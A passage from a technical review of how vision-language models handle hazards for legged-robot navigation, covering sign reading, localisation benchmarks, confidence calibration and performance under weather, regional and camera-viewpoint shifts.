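A "slight" contact was a single, minor touch. The researchers attribute ROAM's three contacts largely to imprecise avoidance of thin parts, such as the legs. A leg 12 cm wide covers only three of ROAM's map cells, so an outline that is one cell short on each side includes only one of them. The same error would barely matter around the torso, which covers more cells.

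ROAM made contact with the mannequin three times in ten trials, while the geometric planner hit it every time. ROAM's contact rate would still be unacceptable if a real person were lying on the trail.

### Signs

A hazard described on a sign is harder to locate than a lake because the words usually refer to something other than the sign itself. In one of ROAM's tests, wooden pallets formed a path across grass. When the researchers put a "do not step here" sign on a pallet, the robot walked only on the grass. When they put that sign on the grass together with a mine warning, it walked only on the pallets. The VLM had to use the sign's position to determine which surface it applied to.

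The researchers then compared several VLMs on 12 photographs with signs. The table shows the IoU of the resulting risk maps, next to the scores for ordinary terrain in the 372 simulated scenes:

| VLM | Ordinary terrain | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.851 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 0.790 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.836 | 0.686 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 0.800 | 0.562 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.837 | 0.521 |
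| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.656 | 0.416 |

Gemma 3 4B nearly matches GPT-4o on ordinary terrain but falls far behind on signs. Miki and colleagues found that the smaller models could often read "do not step" but failed to connect the instruction to the right object, such as the pallet under the sign. This matters for robots without a reliable internet connection, which need models small enough to run on board. The comparison uses only 12 photographs, so one or two could change the ranking, but the small models' drop is large.

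In a separate test, the researchers edited the photographs so that the signs said only "danger" or "warning". Gemini 3.5 Flash's IoU fell from 0.904 to 0.841. The model could still infer most of the restrictions from features of the scene, such as construction barriers.

ROAM's use of labels limits how precisely it can apply a sign. Each label has one risk value, and the prompt bans directional words. If a sign forbids one of two identical pallets, ROAM has no simple way to mark only that one as forbidden. A sign that closes a gravel path starting 10 m ahead raises the risk of all the gravel in view, including the part under the robot's feet.

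The robot also has to retain a sign's meaning after the sign leaves view. A few metres past a closure sign, the current images show only an ordinary gravel path, so the VLM depends on earlier notes in its prompt to keep treating the path as closed. ROAM includes the last three notes, which cover about 30 seconds at one query every 10 seconds. The closure stays in the prompt longer only if the VLM repeats it in newer notes.

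A sign can also come into view and leave it between two queries. ROAM therefore runs a separate sign detector, which pauses the robot and sends the sign's part of the image to the VLM. On a campus course, the robot read a roadworks sign, left the gravel path for the grass, and returned to the path after a second sign marked the end of the works. Miki and colleagues ran this course only once. If the robot had missed the second sign, the closure would have lasted until it dropped out of the notes, even if the works had ended. Anyone can also change the map by putting up a sign, because the VLM follows any sign it recognises.

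### When the VLM does the locating

Developers could ask the VLM for positions directly, without a separate segmenter. In *WILDROADBENCH*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 25 VLMs this way on 1,061 drone photographs of roads. Each model had to draw boxes around damage or hazards such as cracks, potholes and standing water. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the reference box was at least 0.5.

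The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, found 689 of the 1,394 marked regions and drew 705 incorrect boxes. Its F1 score was 62.3% on water and 33.3% on cracks. Its average precision, which also accounts for the confidence of each box, was 42.1%, but it fell to 14.7% when averaged over stricter overlap requirements, up to 0.95. Many of the boxes counted as correct were therefore only roughly in place.

Liu and colleagues describe three patterns in the errors:

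- Models often found the right area around a small object but drew a box that was too large or badly aligned.
- Models that reasoned at greater length did not necessarily locate things better. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL 8B scored 14.8%, against 21.3% for the standard version.
- Weak models failed in different ways. Some drew many boxes around anything that looked like damage, while others drew few boxes or put them far from the target.

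Arithmetic partly explains the first pattern. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is off by 5 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is 0.82. For a box of 20 by 20 pixels, the same error gives an IoU of 0.39, which counts as a miss. A robot that adds a safety margin around every hazard could tolerate this error, so the benchmark is stricter here than navigation requires.

The second pattern is weaker evidence about spatial ability than it seems, because some thinking models used up their output limit before they gave any coordinates. One of the weak models often returned the same box near the centre, whatever the image showed. A program that checked only the format of the answer would have accepted that box.

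These photographs were taken from 50 to 200 m above the road, so the scores do not transfer directly to a robot on the ground. Newer models may also do better. But the results fit the earlier comparison on ROAM's photographs, in which VLMs identified terrain much better than they drew paths.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CapNav*, provide counts of invented obstacles, though only for indoor spaces. They gave VLMs a video tour of a building and a description of a person or robot, then asked whether that person or robot could get from one place to another. In 1,500 answers, they found these errors:

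| Error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Impossible route, for example between places with no direct connection | 659 |
| Invented obstacle, such as a closed door | 418 |
| Ignored dimensions, such as a doorway too narrow for the robot | 191 |
| Contradicted the description of the person or robot | 10 |

An invented obstacle is a false alarm, and an ignored dimension is a false-safe error. False-safe errors look less common here, but only about a fifth of the benchmark's questions involve a narrow passage or a tight turn. If the same share of the 1,500 answers did, the models overlooked the problem in roughly two thirds of those cases.

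Extra video frames led some models to report more obstacles that were not there. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the task, its overall score rose from 45% to 55%, but it often reported passable corridors as blocked.

### Tracing an error to its source

To fix an error, developers need to know which step caused it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested whether that step can be identified when VLMs answer factual questions about pictures of landmarks, celebrities, plants and animals. After a wrong answer about where an insect lives, for example, they checked whether the model could recognise the insect. If it could, they asked again with the insect named in the question. A correct answer then meant that the model had the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture. To study bad images, they also blurred or otherwise degraded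 pictures until the model no longer recognised the subject.

The researchers then tried to predict the type of failure from the model's internal signals before it answered. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect:

| Distinction | Best average score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unfamiliar subject or degraded image | 97.0 | 31.4 |
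| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Fact unknown or not recalled | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The signals identified degraded images very well, but the damage was artificial, and real fog or mud on a lens may affect the model differently. The signals barely separated missing knowledge from failed recall. Vo and colleagues warn that their categories describe how a model behaves in these tests, not the true cause of each error. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a robot that uses a commercial VLM over the internet doesn't have.

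The general approach of correcting one step at a time would still work on recorded robot data. Developers could ask four questions about each failure:

1. Did the VLM name the hazard and give it a suitable risk?
2. Given the correct name, did the segmenter mark the right pixels?
3. Given a hand-drawn outline, did the software fill the right map cells?
4. Given a correct map, did the robot stay out of the marked area?

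For ROAM's fence, the answer to the first question is yes and to the second is no. For the cliff, developers would need to continue to the fourth question, because the outdated waypoints might have led the robot the wrong way even with a correct map. Someone has to label the right answer at each step, so developers can use the tests to explain a failure afterwards but not to warn the robot while it is walking.

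## What the confidence score means, and when it misleads

Many systems compare a confidence score with a threshold before the robot acts on a label. If the score is too low, the robot stops, looks again or treats the ground as unknown. At least five numbers serve as this score, and they measure different things.

| Score | How software obtains it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax share | Compares a patch with every listed phrase and turns the similarities into shares | How much better one phrase fits than the others on the list |
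| Mask score × pixel score | SAM 3 rates each mask as a whole and each pixel in it | How well a region fits a phrase, and whether the pixel belongs to that region |
| Token probability | Reads the probability the VLM gave to the word or letter it wrote | How strongly the VLM preferred this answer to other wordings |
| Stated confidence | Prompts the VLM to write a number next to its answer | Which number the VLM tends to write after such an answer |
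| Agreement | Runs the same query several times and compares the answers | How stable the answer is |

A single confidence score can also combine two kinds of doubt. Alamikkotervo and Ojala multiply SAM 3's mask score by its pixel score, so a pixel can reach 0.54 in two ways. If the mask score is 0.6 and the pixel score is 0.9, the region may not be water at all. If the scores are reversed, the region is probably water but the pixel may lie outside it. A wider safety margin would help in the second case, which is typical of a shoreline, but would be useless in the first.

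### Why a softmax always finds a match

Suppose a robot looks at a pond, and its list contains only "grass", "mud" and "gravel". The invented similarities are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17, so no phrase fits well. The shares then depend almost entirely on the temperature τ:

| Temperature τ | Grass | Mud | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
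| 0.005 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |

At Alamikkotervo and Ojala's setting of τ = 0.01, the model labels the pond "grass" with 84% confidence. If the list had included "water" with a similarity of 0.26, water would have received 99.7%. Subtracting 0.1 from all three original similarities would not change the confidences, so softmax discards the one sign that nothing on the list fits, which is that every similarity is low.

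SAM 3 scores each phrase separately, so a pond can get a low score for all of them. Token probabilities can have the same problem as softmax shares. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) gives the VLM lettered options and computes their probabilities by applying softmax to those letters alone. If the options are path, grass and mud, a pond again has to be classified as one of the three.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured how well a confidence threshold can catch such forced errors. They ran six image classifiers on 50,000 photographs twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then without the correct one, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. With a threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers from the first round, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were right. For CLIP, the figure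 was 46%, compared with 38% with no threshold. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers right kept at most 11% of the correct ones.

The raw similarity worked worse than the softmax share for all five classifiers on which the researchers compared the two. Adding more names to the list did not solve the problem, because the classifiers then confused more of the names with each other. These models are old, the photographs show everyday objects, and a robot with a sensible list would meet unlisted things less often than this test assumes.

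ROAM's "other" label catches an unlisted object only if the segmenter scores "other" above every name on the list.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it agrees with the actual rate of being right. Of all the patches labelled with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should have the correct label. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts N answers into bins by confidence and computes:

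ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and the other two terms are that bin's share of correct answers and its average confidence. In this invented example, a model has labelled 1,000 patches "safe" or "unsafe":

| Confidence | Patches | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.65 | 200 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
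| 0.65–0.85 | 300 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.85–1.00 | 500 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The expected calibration error is 0.13. In the highest-confidence bin, one label in five is wrong, although the scores imply one in 20.

A map with a low ECE can still be dangerous. *DA-Cal* (2026) points out that evaluating pixel by pixel creates a severe imbalance between classes. Suppose a pond covers 2% of the pixels and grass covers the rest, and a model labels every pixel "grass" with a confidence of 0.98. Its ECE is zero because it is right on 98% of the pixels, even though it has marked the whole pond as safe.

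### Ranking, and what a stop rule needs

The model in the pond example is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the pond the same score as the grass, so the score gives the robot no reason to stop at the water. The model lacks ranking, the ability to give wrong answers lower scores than correct ones. A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

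Calibration and ranking are independent, and a stop rule needs good ranking first. Halving every score would ruin a well-calibrated model's calibration without changing its ranking, and a designer could compensate by halving the threshold. Adjusting the threshold can't fix poor ranking, because any threshold that stops the robot at ponds would also stop it on much of the grass.

Calibration becomes necessary when designers want to calculate the threshold from costs. If p is the probability that the ground is safe, D the cost of a detour and H the cost of entering a hazard, the robot should go ahead only if:

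p > 1 − D / H

If falling into a lake is 1,000 times as bad as taking a detour, the robot should go ahead only when p, the probability that the ground is safe, exceeds 0.999. The score therefore has to be accurate near the top of its range, where the risk at 0.99 is ten times the risk at 0.999. Expected calibration error (ECE) barely changes if the score is 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99, because this mistake adds less than 0.01 to the total.

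### How well VLM scores rank answers

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores on 12 open-weight VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from general image benchmarks, not robot footage. The table shows the results for short answers, which are most like a terrain label. "Coverage" is the largest share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%.

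| Score | AUROC | Coverage | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 33% | 1 |
| Token entropy at the normal low temperature | 0.62 | 32% | 1 |
| Probability of "true" when the VLM checks its own answer | 0.69 | 45% | 2 |
| Token entropy at a higher temperature | 0.75 | 49% | 2 |
| Agreement across ten answers, best version | 0.76 | 51% | 11 |

Token entropy measures how evenly the VLM spreads its probability over possible next words. At a low temperature, nearly every answer looks certain, as in the pond example. A second run at a higher temperature recovers much of the lost information.

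Stated confidence did worst on AUROC. Across all the benchmarks, 80.7% of the stated scores that software could read were the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement among the ten answers did best, but on multiple-choice questions those answers had only about one or two distinct meanings on average. A VLM choosing from a short list of terrain types will probably also repeat the same answer, even when it is wrong.

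Perfect ranking would have given 78% coverage, and even the best confidence score fell well short of that. An error rate of 20% is also far too high for a robot that must avoid hazards such as lakes. The researchers conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment.

They also recalibrated every score on a small labelled sample. Each score then had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than assigning every answer the same error rate. Some of the scores ranked answers far better than a constant could, but this difference did not show up in their ECE.

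Newer VLMs may do better, though the evidence is mixed. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that VLMs' stated confidence was still poorly calibrated, but notably better in models that use images as part of their reasoning. But reasoning can make token probabilities less useful. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), three VLMs rated emotions in videos, and nearly all their token probabilities rose to almost 1 when reasoning was switched on, probably because the reasoning already contains the answer and the model then only copies it out.

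Researchers also haven't settled whether to use stated or token confidence for text-only models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better score can depend on how researchers measure it, even for identical answers.

### Does stated confidence depend on what the model sees?

A VLM can be wrong because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly about what it saw. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state a separate confidence for each. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number:

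c = 2 × c_visual × c_reasoning / (c_visual + c_reasoning)

With a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

The training used 12,000 visual reasoning problems with known answers, but there were no labels for whether the models read the images correctly. In place of those labels, the researchers hid 80% of each image, measured how much the model's word probabilities changed, and combined this with the model's certainty about each word in its description. A description counted as reliable if it depended strongly on the image and the model's certainty was high.

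The table shows averages over 13 benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3-VL:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.421 | 0.098 | 0.524 | 0.763 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.401 | 0.071 | 0.553 | 0.764 |

Without the visual training signal, splitting the confidence in two lowered the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly, from 0.167 with an earlier training method to 0.164.

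Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from one benchmark, which made its questions unanswerable. The original 4-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70, while the trained model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22. This is a large improvement, but a missing image is much easier to notice than a pond that looks like grass.

In September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, examined the same trained models and found a weakness that ECE and AUROC had missed. They ran three tests:

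1. They replaced the model's written description of the image with a different one and kept everything else the same. In the smaller original model, the stated confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons. In the trained version, it barely changed in 82% to 90%.
2. They hid the model's whole written analysis just before it stated its confidence. On average, this lowered the smaller original model's confidence by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the trained version, confidence rose by 0.012.
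3. They looked for phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and measured the confidence just before and just after each one. It changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and neither showed a consistent drop.

The first comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training. The researchers averaged the change in the trained model's visual and reasoning confidence, but a new description of the image should mainly affect its visual confidence.

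Confidence may still depend on the image. Yang and colleagues hid only the written analysis, leaving the image and the question available, and when Xiao and colleagues removed the images, the trained model's confidence fell sharply. Most plausibly, the model estimates how hard a question is, then outputs a confidence that suits questions of that difficulty. This can produce a good ECE, and even a fair AUROC, without the model checking its particular answer.

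This would be a serious flaw in a robot, because its VLM could write that a surface reflects the sky and might be water, then still report its usual terrain confidence of 0.9. Both studies used mostly math and other reasoning problems, so nobody knows how large the effect is on trails.

### Segmenters have no published outdoor calibration test

No published study appears to have measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of an open-vocabulary segmenter on outdoor terrain. Alamikkotervo and Ojala report accuracy and IoU, and write that strict calibration "cannot be assumed", which is why they gave the shape information an adjustable exponent. They settled on 0.25, whereas an exponent of 1 would be correct if both sources gave calibrated and independent probabilities.

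Some systems nevertheless treat the scores as probabilities. Capezzuto and colleagues use a segmenter's softmax scores as the probability of each terrain class, and *TRACE* (2026) uses prompt scores as evidence in a statistical estimate of traversability. Both may work well in practice, but their estimates are only as meaningful as the scores they use.

The closest calibration test used everyday scenes. In *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026) let segmenters give each pixel several plausible labels. Using a list of 150 possible labels, they set a score threshold so that 10% of pixels would be missing the correct label. They then extended the list to 845. For four of the five segmenters, the share of pixels missing the correct label rose to between 13.8% and 15.4%. The fifth gave 8.8 labels per pixel when 5.3 would have been enough.

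This happens because a label's score depends on the other names on the list. Three of the segmenters discard low-scoring names only when the list has more than 256, so that part of the effect would not arise on a robot with ten labels. The other causes, softmax and internal comparisons between labels, also affect short lists. ROAM's list can change every 10 seconds, so a threshold tested with one list may not work with the next.

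The robot would get little warning. In one segmenter, the number of labels per pixel rose only from 1.91 to 2.16, but needed to reach 3.47.

The same score can also mean different things in different models. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) chose the best threshold for each of four detectors and segmenters on a labelled dataset, which was 0.2 for two of them and 0.15 for the other two. Ku and colleagues gave SAM 3 twice the gain of Grounded SAM 2 to compensate for the two models' different score ranges.

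A standard threshold of 0.5 can therefore hide objects the model has found. *TWS-V* (2026) describes a small test of SAM 3 on video from smart glasses, with 12 cases in which the named object was visible exactly once. At that threshold, SAM 3 returned no mask in seven of them. With no threshold, its highest-scoring mask was right in 10 of the 12, but SAM 3 would then also return a mask when the object was absent.

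### Why a risk of 0.3 is not a 30% chance of harm

Most of these scores concern whether a label is right. The risk value in a hazard map is a different quantity, even though it also runs from 0 to 1. With Miki and colleagues' example values of 0.1 for path, 0.5 for grass and 1.0 for lake, two very different pixels get the same risk:

| Pixel | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half path, half grass | 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/2 | 0.3 |
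| Seven ninths path, two ninths lake | 0.1 × 7/9 + 1.0 × 2/9 | 0.3 |

The first pixel is harmless whichever label is right. The second has a 22% chance of being lake, if the shares are calibrated. A planner that receives only the 0.3 can't distinguish them, so a system that must avoid water should also keep the lake's share as a separate number.

Even if the shares were calibrated, the total would not be a probability of harm, because the label values are not probabilities either. ROAM's prompt defines the scale only as running from safe to risky, and does not specify the type of harm or the distance. If a risk of 0.1 meant a 10% chance of harm per metre, a robot would have a 0.5% chance of walking 50 m of path unharmed, yet ROAM's robot walked most of a 10.1 km trail. A designer can use the numbers to compare routes, but can't add them up to find out whether a mission is safe enough.

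*PIVOT* (2026) prompts GPT-5 to rate expected power consumption, vibration and wheel slip, each from 0 to 1, instead of giving a single undefined value. These are still ratings, but a robot can measure all three quantities as it drives, so developers could check the ratings and correct them.

### What recalibration can fix

Several methods can improve a score without retraining the model. They need different amounts of labelled data:

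| Method | What it does | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Makes all scores more or less extreme | Images with labelled pixels |
| Platt scaling | Stretches and shifts one score | Answers or trials marked right or wrong |
| Prompt ensemble | Averages the score over several wordings | None for the average, some to set a threshold |
| Repeated sampling | Measures agreement between answers | None for the agreement, some to set a threshold |
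| Fixed reference list | Stops a label's score from depending on the other requested names | None for the conversion, some to set a threshold |

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number T before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels in a held-out set most probable. In the example with 1,000 patches, a T of about 2.1 would lower the average confidence in the top bin from 0.95 to 0.80, which matches the bin's accuracy, and reduce the ECE from 0.13 to about 0.01.

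But temperature scaling would not correct the 100 wrong labels in the top bin. With only two labels, it leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged, so a stop rule could not separate those errors from correct answers any better than before. It also never changes which label scores highest and can't add a missing phrase, so the pond would still be labelled "grass", only with less confidence.

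More flexible methods adjust each class separately. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, tested such methods on fixed-class segmenters for everyday and medical images. These methods can change correct labels and make the segmentation worse, because developers usually fit them on a small labelled set. The researchers developed versions that keep the original labels and still calibrate well. A single temperature for the whole image may also fit poorly at a shoreline, since segmenters are often miscalibrated near boundaries.

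*TAG* (2026) tried correcting only SAM 3's score for whether an object is present, without changing the masks. The best correction reached 39.6 out of 100 on a standard segmentation measure. Adapting how the text guides segmentation added another 7.3 points, so inaccurate presence scores were only part of the problem.

Prompt ensembles need no labels. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested them on four models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. A language model rephrased each instruction, and the software averaged the confidence over all the versions. This consistently reduced the calibration error, although only in simulation. They also used Platt scaling, which replaces a confidence c with:

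g(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αc + β)))

The software learns α and β from trials that succeeded or failed.

For terrain, an ensemble could average the scores for "gravel path" and "gravel trail". The result would depend less on the exact wording, but a single poor phrase could badly distort the average. Ku and colleagues' simulated rover never reached its goal on Mars with the prompt "area", so including that word could lower the scores of good ground.

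Repeated sampling, like ZeST's averaging, helps only when errors vary from one answer to the next. ROAM averages the VLM's last three values for each label. If the map uses this average, a path whose risk rises from 0.1 to 1.0 would appear as 0.4, then 0.7, and reach 1.0 only with the third answer, 20 seconds after the first. Averaging also hides disagreement between answers, which could have been a useful warning.

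Every method in the table needs labelled examples, if only to choose the threshold, and a robot at a new site has none. Developers can use examples from another site if conditions there are similar enough. The examples must also include enough hazards. If only ten of 1,000 labelled patches show ponds, the fit depends on those ten for water, and they may all come from the same pond.

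## When conditions, prompts or models change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which a robot uses it. With a VLM, it is hard to judge whether two sites are similar enough for test results from one to apply to the other. Developers of a network trained on terrain labels can look through its training images, and WildScenes explains its networks' failure on fences this way. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial VLM. Even in zero-shot use, a VLM's training data will cover some scenes much better than others, and may include millions of photographs of sunny footpaths but very few of a flooded pasture at dusk.

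A newer VLM may have trained on the images used to test it. RUGD has been public since 2019 and RELLIS-3D since 2020, so the model's training data may include their images, or published figures that show the correct labels in colour. The model would then score higher on these datasets than on an unfamiliar trail. Developers can avoid this by testing on their own unpublished photographs.

### Weather and light

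*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on road recordings in rain, sleet, snow and fog. Each model received a camera image and lidar and radar data drawn as overhead pictures, then answered multiple-choice questions. One task was to judge whether a sensor showed a given object fully, partly or not at all.

The researchers also trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, first in normal weather and then in bad weather. The table shows accuracy on the visibility task, in percent:

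| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.6 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 34.8 |
| After training in normal weather | 65.4 | 60.4 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 53.5 |
| After further training in bad weather | 68.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.4 |

The second row is a clear case of distribution shift. Training in normal weather raised the score in normal weather by 24 points but lowered it in snow by 7, so testing only in normal weather would have missed the drop. A second stage of training in bad weather closed most of the gap, but it also used a different training method.

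The untrained models show no such pattern. Yan and colleagues conclude that most models do worse in bad weather, but Gemini scored slightly higher in fog than in normal weather, and GPT-5 did best in sleet. Bad weather changes which answers are correct, so a model that often answers "partly" could score higher without perceiving the scene any better. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is also doubtful, because the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to refine the labels and questions before people checked them.

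The decision results matter more for a robot. GPT-5 chose the cautious action in 92% of cases and Gemini in nearly 100%, but they identified the source of the risk in only 53% and 68%. A model that always chose caution might do just as well at choosing actions, but a hazard map depends on identifying the source. A robot that slows down in fog can still walk into a pond if it doesn't know where the pond is.

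Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherReasonSeg*, tested whether models could outline an object from a description. They added artificial weather to clear photographs, so the same images serve as their own baseline. The scores are IoU in percent, averaged over images:

| Model | Clear | Light snow | Heavy snow | Heavy fog | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Zero | 62.6 | 53.2 | 45.9 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
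| Seg-R1 | 60.8 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 42.3 |
| LISA | 53.6 | 41.5 | 38.2 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| Grounded SAM | 26.0 | 22.9 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 |

For every model except Grounded SAM, light snow caused more than half the loss that heavy snow did. If real snow has the same effect, a rule that stops the robot only in heavy snow would stop it too late. However, some of the loss in light snow may come from the artificial effects themselves.

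The researchers then used real road photographs. SAM 2, which received the correct box around each object, scored between 75% and 82% in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Seg-Zero, the best of the models that had to find the object from a description, scored 40.6% in fog and 28.9% at night. A model could therefore still trace most outlines in bad weather when it was given the object's location. Matching the description to the right part of the image was harder, as on ROAM's hikes. But the study has no clear-weather photographs of the same streets, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to weather.

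### Bad weather off-road

In ORAD-3D, Min and colleagues' off-road dataset, 23% of the frames are in darkness and 16% are at twilight. Its 57,808 frames come from 145 drives of about 100 m each, or roughly 400 frames per drive, so the dataset is less varied than one would expect from its size. The test set contains only 343 frames of snow, which could all come from a single drive.

Min and colleagues used the dataset to test whether VLMs can plan a path. Zero-shot Qwen2.5-VL failed 82.6% of the time, and two driving systems built around VLMs failed 57.6% and 55.6%. They pooled these results over all weather and lighting conditions, so the share of failures due to fog or darkness is unknown. It may be small, since VLMs also draw paths badly in good conditions.

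OTAS scored highly at finding drivable ground on ORFD, which Min and colleagues list as including rain, snow, fog and darkness, so it probably coped with at least some bad weather. However, that score is also pooled across conditions, and it only measures how well OTAS separates drivable from non-drivable ground. The zero-shot scores on RELLIS-3D cover water, mud and fences, but that dataset has no extreme weather.

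A system can also rely more on lidar when the camera image is poor. *Wild-Drive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model trained on ORAD-3D, so it isn't zero-shot. For questions about obstacles, traversability and what to do next, a small network chooses whether to use the camera, the lidar or both. The researchers trained this network by randomly removing one sensor's data and rewarding it for choosing what remained. At night, it chose the lidar for more of the questions about obstacles and traversability.

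Removing an image entirely is an easier case than fog, however, because a foggy image still contains plausible shapes, and the network has to detect that they are unreliable. Wang and colleagues don't report separate scores for each type of weather. They also generated the reference answers with a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which labelled traversability from the camera images alone. If that model missed a puddle in the dark, the reference answer would be wrong, and a model that also missed it would be marked correct.

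ROAM's main field trials took place in daylight with generally good visibility. Miki and colleagues also ran the robot along a path with snow on both sides, where it stayed on the asphalt while a geometry-only planner chose a route through the snow, but they did not extensively test heavy fog, heavy rain, night or strong backlight. They argue that the robot could fall back on lidar and depth cameras if the images became useless, but the software would first have to detect the problem. ROAM's prompt makes this harder, because it instructs the VLM to leave weather and lighting out of its analysis. This prevents useless labels such as "sunny sky", but it also makes the VLM less likely to report that the scene is too dark to judge.

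### Region and local practice

A model may also interpret roads and customs better in some countries than in others. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open VLMs on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, with hazards such as rickshaws, waterlogging, roadside markets and pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings.

The models judged whether a hazard was present with an accuracy of 88.0% to 89.2%. This sounds good, but 445 of the 500 images contained a hazard, so always answering yes would have scored 89.0%. The models did worse on the type of hazard:

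| Method | Correct type of hazard | High-severity cases found (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.2% | 3 |
| InternVL3 8B | 35.0% | 0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 27.6% | 13 |
| Always answering "rickshaw or easybike" | 41.0% | – |

The last row is derived from the study's labels and does not appear in the study itself. Qwen came close to this strategy, giving that answer for 426 images, although it was correct for only 205 of the 500. InternVL3 had the highest overall accuracy on severity, at 61.2%, but it missed every high-severity case, so a robot that relied on it would have treated the worst hazards as moderate.

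The researchers also marked 285 scenes in which a model might wrongly assume Western road features such as zebra crossings. When the models had to flag these scenes, the best model caught about five. This test measures whether a model recognises the risk of a wrong assumption, not how often it makes one.

These results don't prove that the region caused the errors, because the study has no matching set of scenes from Europe or North America, and such small models might fail there too. The severity labels are also partly subjective, and only one person labelled each image before a reviewer checked it. Isolating the effect of region would require asking the same questions about similar hazards from several countries.

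Some rules differ from place to place and can't be seen in an image. Staying off pastures was right for ROAM's robot in Switzerland, but it would cause needless detours where the public may cross them. An operator can put such a rule in the prompt if someone knows it.

### Viewpoint and camera

Most photographs in a VLM's training data were probably taken by people standing up, whereas a small robot's camera may sit at knee height. Suppose a puddle stretches from 4 m to 5 m ahead. The table compares a camera 1.5 m above the ground, roughly the height of a car roof, with one at 0.6 m. The reflection figures come from the standard Fresnel equations for still water:

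| Camera height | Vertical angle the puddle covers | Light reflected at its near edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 3.9° | 13% |
| 0.6 m | 1.7° | 40% |

From the lower camera, the puddle takes up less than half the height in the image and looks much more like the sky or trees it reflects. A model tested on images from a car could therefore find puddles less reliably on a small robot. The stair test by Miki and colleagues also showed that viewpoint affects a VLM's answers.

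Motion blur gets worse in poor light because the camera needs a longer exposure. If a robot turns at 60° per second, a 10 ms exposure smears the image by 0.6°, or about two pixels at the resolution ROAM sends to its VLM. At dusk, a 50 ms exposure would smear it by about ten pixels, which is more than the width of a person's leg at 3 m (12 cm, or about seven pixels).

Dirt on the lens hides the same pixels in every frame, so averaging over frames does not remove the error. Ordinary software could look for a patch that stays still while the rest of the image moves, and warn the operator without involving the VLM.

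### How much the wording matters

Miki and colleagues tested how far ROAM's results depend on its prompt. They removed or reworded parts of it and ran each version with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 372 simulated terrain scenes and 12 photographs with signs:

| Prompt | Terrain IoU | Signs IoU | Signs precision | Signs recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
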